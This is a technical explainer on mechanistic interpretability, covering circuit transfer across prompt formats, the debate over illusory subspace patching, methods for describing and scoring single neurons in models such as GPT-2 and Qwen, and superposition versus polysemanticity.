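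On the indirect-object task, replacing the names with letters caused failure in both directions in all three models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching between prompts with three people and prompts with filler text also caused failure in both directions. The circuits in these pairs still overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48. For arithmetic and sequence completion, no pair of variants failed in both directions.

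A transfer test is convincing only if it can detect two mechanisms when there are two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked this by training models to use one of two routes, retrieving the answer from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on a token at the start of the prompt. Circuits transferred almost perfectly within a route, with an average score of 0.999, but the average between routes was −0.06. On the paper's two main tasks, circuits found with common and rare tokens had transfer scores of 0.81 to 0.99. This suggests the model used largely the same mechanism for both, even where the circuits looked different.

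A circuit sometimes fails to transfer because the model is limited, not because researchers misidentified the circuit. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found circuits for sums written in digits, then measured whether the models used them for sums written in words. When a model didn't use the circuit, it almost always got the worded problem wrong. Using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer, so other steps must matter too.

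The dispute over how interpretable neurons are also came to include the choice of inputs. On 14 November 2026, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters published *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the essays by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues from the interpretability company Goodfire. testingthewaters argues that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so success on familiar text is weak evidence that a method will do its job. The post proposes testing the neuron explanations on random text, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, glitch tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A useful explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

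testingthewaters did not run these tests, so the post gives no evidence that neurons are harder to interpret on such inputs. But the transfer failures above make it risky to assume that they aren't. Neuron descriptions can also change with the dataset, even when the neuron itself stays the same.

### When patching creates the effect

Held-out sentences can't rule out every false result. Researchers often patch a direction instead of a single unit, since a feature may be spread over many neurons. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the patch changes only the part of the activations that lies along it:

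new activations = old activations + (v · source activations − v · old activations) × v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

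Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations from 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as if the patch had replaced the input, but h₃ hasn't changed. The difference between the two inputs came from h₁, which can't affect the output, and the patch copied part of that difference into h₂, which can.

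Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They looked at an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect, to find a direction for the position of the repeated name. The table shows the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

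| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP block depended on the part of the direction that can't influence the output, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The effect in the residual stream passed both checks. The evaluation used different names, objects, places and templates from training, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the MLP result.

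MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, and checking how the direction works as well as its effect on the model's output. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

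Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the test can reject a good direction. In the toy network, changes that leave 2h₂ + h₃ the same don't affect the output, so even the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part. Removing that part turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along that vector gives an output of only 1.8.

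This figure depends on leaving the new vector at its shorter length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, it gives 5 again, but so does the suspicious direction after the same treatment. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. The test therefore can't identify the good direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It did separate the two trained directions in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

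Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP patch made the model choose the intended name only 4.2% of the time, which they considered a failure to find anything. They noted that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2 small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on this task. Removing 46.7% of the average logit difference lowers those odds to roughly 6 or 7 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one block. Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could have just learned to produce one particular answer.

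Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues still disagree about what counts as part of the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a real fact about the geometry of the activations. They compare the toy network to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that the MLP block contains two directions for name position whose effects normally cancel. They thought this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so the patch's success is poor evidence that the original block learned anything about them.

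## Working out what a single neuron does

Researchers adjust a trained direction until patching it gives the desired result. Describing single neurons avoids this problem because the network's own weights already fix each neuron's inputs and output. But researchers still choose the neuron's label, usually after looking at a small sample of inputs, and a label that fits the sample well can still be a poor description of the neuron.

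A full description covers what raises or lowers the neuron's activation and what the neuron then does to the model's output.

### What changes the activation

Most researchers start by running the model on a large body of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token and reading the passages where it was highest. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, using the top 20 of 50,000 passages. These passages led to better descriptions than random ones did.

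Researchers can also start from a property and look for a neuron that responds to it. Feucht and Bau describe a study by Wes Gurnee and co-authors, who trained probes that could use only one neuron. If one neuron's activations are enough to separate Python code from other text, that neuron is probably related to Python. But the researcher has to guess the right property. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one may have separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and online shouting. A probe for capitals would only partly match each of these separate neurons.

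#### Weaker activations

The inputs that activate a neuron most can mislead because weaker activations may have a different cause. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on every test image. They then added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

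| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's effect, all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 85% |

One popular method bases its description of a neuron on the 15 images that activate it most, which leaves out more than 99% of the average neuron's effect. This matters for neurons like number 136 in the last group of layers, which responds strongly to snow and skiing but less strongly to dog-like animals.

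A simple way to catch such cases is to sort the inputs by activation, divide them into bands and look at a few random examples from each band. Oikarinen and Weng went further and described each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. For neuron 136, it might look like this:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(snow) + w₂ × P(dog)

Here P is the probability that the image contains the concept, and the weights come from fitting the formula to the whole range of activations. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neurons' activations with predictions from such formulas, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

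#### Inputs made for the purpose

Real examples can't always separate causes that occur together. Most photographs of ski slopes contain both snow and skiers, so a researcher who wants to know which one activates a neuron needs a picture with only one of them.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe two systems that make such inputs automatically. SASC collects the short phrases that activate a unit most, has a language model summarise them, and then has the model write new text that fits the summary. The score for the summary is

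(mean activation on the new text − mean activation on unrelated text) / standard deviation of the activation

SASC recovered 88% of the meanings in a test on artificial units with known meanings. With heavy noise or a restricted set of phrases, it recovered about 67%. The other system, MAIA, is an agent that studies image networks in several rounds. It can generate a picture of a skier on snow, change the snow to sand, check how the activation changes, and use the result to plan its next experiment.

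Another option is feature visualization, which produced images of curves for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Feucht and Bau trace the method to Dumitru Erhan's work in 2009. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, it produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for those in late layers.

Text is harder to optimise than images because it consists of separate tokens, so "snow" can't be changed gradually into "sand" the way a pixel's colour can be adjusted. The blog post *What does BERT dream of?* describes an attempt to apply the method to BERT, with disappointing results.

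### What the neuron adds to the output

An MLP neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream. If we ignore the final normalisation, its direct effect on the logit of a token t is

direct effect = activation × (w_out · u_t)

where u_t is the vector that the model multiplies by the final residual stream to get that token's logit. Researchers compute w_out · u_t for every token in the vocabulary and sort the results. This is what it means to project the output vector onto the vocabulary, and it requires no text at all, only the weights.

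Suppose the product is −0.20 for "John" and 0.10 for "Mary". The gated neuron from the earlier example had an activation of 5.28 or −5.28, depending on the sign of its up-projection.

| Token | w_out · u_t | Effect at 5.28 | Effect at −5.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | −0.20 | −1.06 | 1.06 |
| Mary | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

A neuron promotes the tokens at the top of the sorted list when its activation is positive and the tokens at the bottom when its activation is negative. Researchers therefore have to describe each sign separately, using its own strongest examples and its own end of the list. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles and counts them as separate units.

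A single description of a neuron can miss what it does. The "John" neuron in Llama promotes "John" through negative activations, so "John" is at the bottom of its list of tokens. Shone and Dunlap point out that an existing automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John" at all. Sometimes even two descriptions are too few. The informative activations of the "again" neuron in OLMo are small and positive, so they are easy to miss among the larger ones.

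A neuron can also usefully lower the scores of tokens. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, that neurons that respond to particular tokens promote likely next tokens but also remove information about the token that activated them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. In the early layers, the typical neuron's output vector points slightly towards the direction that activates it, so the neuron strengthens the signal that activated it, while in the late layers the output vector points slightly away from that direction.

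The projection covers only the direct path to the output. A neuron in an early layer may act mostly through later neurons and heads, so its list of tokens may look meaningless even if the neuron has a clear function.

Ablation includes those indirect effects. If the description is right, ablating the neuron should change the predicted tokens' logits on passages where the neuron is active and have little effect elsewhere. In the example above, setting the neuron to zero when its activation is −5.28 should lower the logit for "John" by about 1.06. If the logit falls by only 0.4, either later components compensated or the neuron was also lowering it indirectly. Whether the activation is replaced with zero or with its average matters here too, especially for a neuron that is usually a little above zero.

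Ablation can also trace a neuron's inputs. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) paired neurons that promote a particular next token with attention heads that help activate them. Ablating a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head had been active.

### Scoring a description

Bills and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons by using them to predict the neurons' activations. An explainer model, GPT-4, received passages with a neuron's activations marked and wrote a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, received only the description and new text, and predicted the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

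Take a neuron that responds only to the word "snow", and suppose the explainer describes it as responding to winter weather.

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from "winter weather" |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 8 | 8 |
| ice | 0 | 8 |
| cold | 0 | 8 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| ran | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.45. If the text also contained 994 other words, all with a real and predicted activation of zero, the correlation would rise only to 0.58, even though the predictions would be right for 998 of the 1,000 words. This makes correlation a stricter measure than accuracy for a neuron that is rarely active. But correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted 0.8 for "snow" and zero for everything else would score 1.

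Bills and colleagues had a stricter test as well, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

Suppose fixing the neuron at its average activation changes the model's output probabilities by 0.010, on some measure of distance, and using the predicted activations changes them by 0.004. The score is then 0.6. The score is negative if the predicted activations change the output more than the average does. This test takes far more compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

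A high score doesn't guarantee that a person could use the description. If the explainer and simulator use a word in the same unusual way, the simulator can predict well from a description that would mislead everyone else. Oikarinen and Weng therefore recommend using different models as explainer and simulator. Bills and colleagues found that human judges preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

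### The results of 2021 and 2023

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of the descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good scores weren't very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, later said that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers, and they fell sharply when the model being described was larger.

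A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 failed to find one, or that GPT-4 failed to apply the description to new text. There was evidence for all three. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and larger explainers did better than smaller ones, so the explainer was part of the problem. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description also helped. The simulator did worse than people too.

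In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in that layer and repeatedly adjusted each one to raise its score, which brought their average to 0.718. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because they selected the directions for the same score they reported. Still, the experiment showed that GPT-4 could describe some directions in the layer much better than it could describe most neurons.

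*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best of these descriptions in two ways. First, a description such as "years in the 1980s" should match all the text that activates the neuron and no other text. Second, if the neuron carries this information, changing its activation should change what the model does with the year. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and changing the activations of the neurons they described had little or no effect on the corresponding behaviour. The paper also questions whether ordinary language is precise enough for describing neurons, since two people can disagree about what "winter weather" includes.

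Later systems rely less on one short description. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's strong activations into separate meanings, then revises the description of each by checking it against the activations. In three open models, its descriptions had higher correlation scores than those from methods that make a single attempt.

#### A meaning that changed with the dataset

An earlier study, Bolukbasi and colleagues' *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), had raised doubts about the examples themselves. It looked at the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, using four datasets. The top sentences from any one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset shared a quite different one. Each neuron had about 2.5 patterns on average.

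Part of the proposed explanation is that each dataset contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The sentences in that slice that activate a neuron most strongly are likely to resemble each other, even if the neuron responds to something much more complicated. Arbitrary combinations of neurons had the same problem, so similar top examples are weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit.

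The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output, not hidden units in an MLP block, so the result may not fully apply to MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that neurons promoting one next token are less likely to change meaning, and its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of the smaller datasets in a large collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text. An easy way to check for this is to collect the strongest examples from several datasets separately and compare the descriptions.

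### The 2026 results on Qwen

By late 2026, researchers had much better explainers. Tigges and colleagues applied them to the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and concluded that most neurons are reasonable units to interpret. They considered three possibilities that would have counted against this conclusion. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable functions, and the meaningful units would instead be groups of neurons or directions. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly might be too varied for any short description to cover. Finally, descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly.

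#### Removing weak activations

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, processes every token.

The chosen experts in a layer together have 4,096 neurons. At each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, for example, it would rise by 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the right next token by about 6%.

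This shows that the model can predict ordinary text nearly as well without most of the weak activations. Different neurons are strongly active at different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. It also doesn't show whether the remaining 320 have understandable meanings, and average loss could rise only slightly even if loss on some rare task rose a lot.

Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's effect on the rest of the model comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of images accounted for only 10% of a neuron's effect, but both results may be right because the methods differed. Oikarinen and Weng studied an image classifier and averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image, which dilutes a strong response in one corner. They also added up the size of every change, whether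 it helped or hurt, so many small changes in both directions make a large total, whereas they would mostly cancel in an average loss. A researcher explaining the model's behaviour on one particular input therefore can't assume that weak activations don't matter.

#### One main function

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier units drive each neuron's activation in different contexts and which later units use its output. They then grouped the contexts where these small circuits were similar, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, and the rest had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

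Grouping passages by circuit is a better test than grouping them by topic, because two passages can look unrelated and still use the neuron in the same way. The number of modes still depends on how similar two circuits must be to belong to one mode, and on how much weight a rare mode gets. A tornado mode that accounts for a tiny share of the neuron's effect overall may account for all of it in a passage about tornadoes.

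#### Predicting the neuron from its description

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three main ways.

A judge model was given a description and asked whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions aren't arbitrary, but random text is an easy alternative. The description "winter weather" would pass this test for a neuron that responds only to "snow", since few random passages are about winter weather. A harder test would use passages that are close to the description but don't activate the neuron, such as passages about ice.

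An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when the neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

Next, a model predicted the activation at each token from the description, much as in 2023. Tigges and colleagues replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and found that this undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Restorable damage is the most that a simulation could undo, which can be less than the total. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could at best undo 0.006 of that, 73% would be about 0.0044, or 44% of the total.

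This test is more convincing than detection because it requires the right activation at the right token and weights errors by how much they affect the model. It is also close to the ablation score that Bills and colleagues found too compute-intensive to use widely. But it covers only strong activations and measures one neuron at a time. Replacing thousands of neurons with predictions from their descriptions might break the model as small errors add up.

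Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This text is the counterpart of the optimised images for InceptionV1, and it is readable. It shows that the descriptions include something that causes strong activations, since text based on a mere correlation would be unlikely to exceed every activation in the sample. Like the optimised images, it reveals little about what causes weaker activations.

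The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the model, the explainers and the measures all changed. But they do rule out the pessimistic reading of the earlier results, that most neurons have no useful short description. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as polysemantic, and the neuron descriptions are most accurate for the strongest activations.

### More neurons per token in larger models

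The experiment that removed weak activations covered only one model, so in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran a version of it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

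In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many at each token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
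| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are sparser therefore depends on whether sparsity is measured by the share of neurons or by their number. The share is useful for comparing a neuron with the others in its layer, but anyone who hopes to explain everything the model does at one token has to consider the number, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read about, even if each has a perfect description.

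Part of the increase may come from how the test sets its limit. The limit is 2.9% of the model's loss, and larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is stricter and requires more neurons. The test allows the loss to rise by 0.087 in a model with a loss of 3.0, but by only 0.058 in one with a loss of 2.0. The stricter limit probably doesn't explain the whole 20-fold increase.

The large numbers also don't conflict with circuits of 100 to 200 neurons like those of Arora and colleagues. A circuit for "are" or "is" only has to account for the difference between two prompts, and the effects of most neurons behind the model's other predictions cancel out. The 2.9% limit applies to all the model's predictions at once.

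Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's chosen experts but left the shared expert fully on. When inneratom-ai recalculated the figure to include the shared expert's neurons, it rose to about 18%. The study also ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be removed too, and the model then needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is still sparser than the 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model.

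The study also questions how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. But an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends an expert mostly numbers, even a neuron that would respond to half the vocabulary will have mostly numbers among its strongest examples.

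To check this, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that earlier findings conflict on how much routing depends on the token itself.

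Tigges and colleagues studied a different model from these two. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the router may do less of the sorting, but inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on that model. Selectivity of this kind is also separate from the descriptions' scores. Even if the router does most of the sorting, a description can correctly predict a neuron's activations, as long as it applies to the tokens that reach the neuron.

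## Why one neuron responds to unrelated inputs

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, probably the best-known polysemantic neuron, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues denied that it responds to anything cats and cars have in common, since they saw no shared feature in the cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts that feature visualization had produced. Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, now says instead that the neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

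Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs, make weights ambiguous. Suppose neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, has a large positive weight to a later neuron that responds to both pets and traffic. The weight may exist because cat faces are evidence of pets, or because car fronts are evidence of traffic. But it also makes every cat count as evidence of traffic, so other weights have to cancel that effect. A researcher has to find those weights to understand the first one. If each neuron has five meanings, one weight can represent 25 possible connections, and a path through three neurons has 125 possible interpretations.

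Contrast pairs partly avoid this problem. If two photographs show the same car and only one also shows a cat, patching neuron 4e:55's activation between them measures the neuron's response to the cat. But this does not show how the neuron responds when the car changes.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers for often treating the two as the same thing.

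The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features and two dimensions. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads out a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others.

| Active features | Activations | Readouts for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
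|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the readout is perfect. When two are active, each is read out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the next layer receives the same input as when none are. The first of the two units is polysemantic because its activation depends on all three features.

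The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The squared error of the triangle is 0 when at most one feature is active, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are, so on average

error of the triangle = 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

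If the network instead drops a feature, the best it can do is always guess its average value, p, which gives an error of p(1 − p).

| Probability that a feature is active | Error of the triangle | Error from dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The triangle is better when each feature is active less than a third of the time. When each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller.

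### What the toy models found

Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 whether ordinary training finds such arrangements. Their networks compressed a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tried to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, a network had to pass five features of decreasing importance through two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

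The switch from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt. In other settings, the feature directions pointed to the corners of triangles and tetrahedra. In networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, some neurons responded to one feature and others to several. These networks could also compute with features in superposition, for example by calculating their absolute values.

Larger layers have room for many more feature directions with little overlap. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.03, so one active feature barely disturbs the readout of another. The number of directions that fit within any fixed limit on overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

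These experiments prove that superposition can happen and explain when it should. They don't establish how much of it there is in a real network, partly because Elhage and colleagues supplied the features and so knew how many there were. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a library whose books can be fantasy, science fiction or historical fiction, in English, Hindi, French or Chinese. A layer that represents these books might have two features (genre and language), seven (one for each genre and each language) or twelve (one for each combination). A layer with ten dimensions would need superposition only if there were twelve features.

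The post also gives a reason why real networks may pack features differently from the toy models. The toy models' training penalised any positive interference, however small, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts.

### Several meanings without superposition

Now suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, but the features' directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons:

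d₁ = (0.71, 0.71)

d₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. If only feature 1 is active, the readouts are 1 and 0, and if both are active, they are 1 and 1. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. No rotation can do that for the triangle, because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Separating features in superposition therefore requires a more complex method, such as a sparse autoencoder, which has more units than the layer has neurons.

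Training can leave features at an angle to the neurons, even though the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes small experiments on tasks such as finding the absolute values of several numbers. The networks had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly with each neuron handling one feature, but training often got stuck at a slightly worse solution. Much wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons were still polysemantic, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the cause.

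The post attributes part of this to the training process and the random starting weights. Those weights connect every neuron to many features by chance, and if a connection does no harm, removing it would not reduce the training error, so training may leave it in place. This kind of polysemanticity would be accidental, and a second training run might mix different features in the same neuron, even though the layer had room for all of them.

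A feature may also not be a direction. The post cites an experiment in which Conjecture, a research company, multiplied the activations of one InceptionV1 layer by a constant, and this changed what later layers represented. Scaling activations doesn't change their direction, so direction alone can't explain the change.

Finally, the neuron may have a single meaning that the researcher doesn't recognise. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical model that monitors a physical system and has a neuron that tracks the system's entropy, roughly a measure of its disorder. The neuron's activation rises both when the system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so someone who had never studied thermodynamics might well call the neuron polysemantic.

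### The evidence from real networks

The best-known evidence for superposition in a real network was the car circuit in InceptionV1. One neuron recognises cars by combining wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues expected a better car detector in the next layer, but the car feature appeared to spread over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They suggested that the network mixed the features because this let it represent more of them with a limited number of neurons. The network rarely needs to recognise a car and a dog in the same picture, so later layers could still distinguish the two.

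A neuron in a later layer could detect cars by combining the activations of several dog neurons, even though none of them responds only to cars. Suppose there are four dog neurons. A dog of a given type activates one of them at 2, while a car activates all four at 1. The later neuron adds up the four activations and subtracts 3. For a car, the result is 4 − 3 = 1, so the neuron becomes active. For a dog, the result is 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero.

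*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for something similar in language models, using probes limited to a few neurons. It found one neuron that responded only to French and another that responded to six unrelated short phrases. Small combinations of such polysemantic neurons were often enough to identify a single concept, which fits the superposition hypothesis well. But even if a probe can recover a concept from a combination of neurons, the model itself may not do so.

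### Cammarata's case against the old examples

Cammarata applies the same objection to the car circuit. In his October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he says that he and Olah misinterpreted the circuit when they found it in 2019. They had assumed that later neurons read the car back out of the dog neurons, as in the four-neuron example, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

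Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, reports that Cammarata's team traced the circuit with gradients and ablations and concluded that the dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. InceptionV1's training set contained many more pictures of dogs than of cars, so feature visualization tended to produce dogs even though the neurons weren't specific to them. The neurons feed into circuits for both cars and dogs.

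This is the easiest part of Cammarata's case to check, because InceptionV1's weights are public. However, positive weights from the front-facing neurons to later car neurons would not settle the question, because they would also be present if the later neurons were recovering a hidden car. To test this, a researcher could copy the four activations caused by a car into a run on a photograph without one. If the later car neuron becomes active, it can recover the car from that combination alone. If it stays inactive until it also receives signals for wheels or windows by another route, Cammarata's account fits better.

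If the evidence from this circuit didn't hold up, the superposition hypothesis would lose its main example in an image network, but superposition could still be present in the thousands of connections nobody has traced.

#### The V shape

According to Leiphone, the new explanation of 4e:55 relies on better feature visualizations and on images that push the neuron's input sum far below zero. The old visualizations reached high activations through shortcuts, and they included whiskers and fur because the training set contained so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that its images activated the neuron more like real photographs do. V shapes, including pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from fireboats, raised the input sum, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

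The contrast between pointed and round objects is good evidence that the neuron responds to V shapes, since wheels should not suppress a neuron for cats and cars. The fireboats and foxes also extend the pattern beyond the original examples. Furry legs fit less well, although two legs can form a V. The whiskers in the 2020 images still need explaining, since they must have raised the activation somehow, even if only by making a V more likely.

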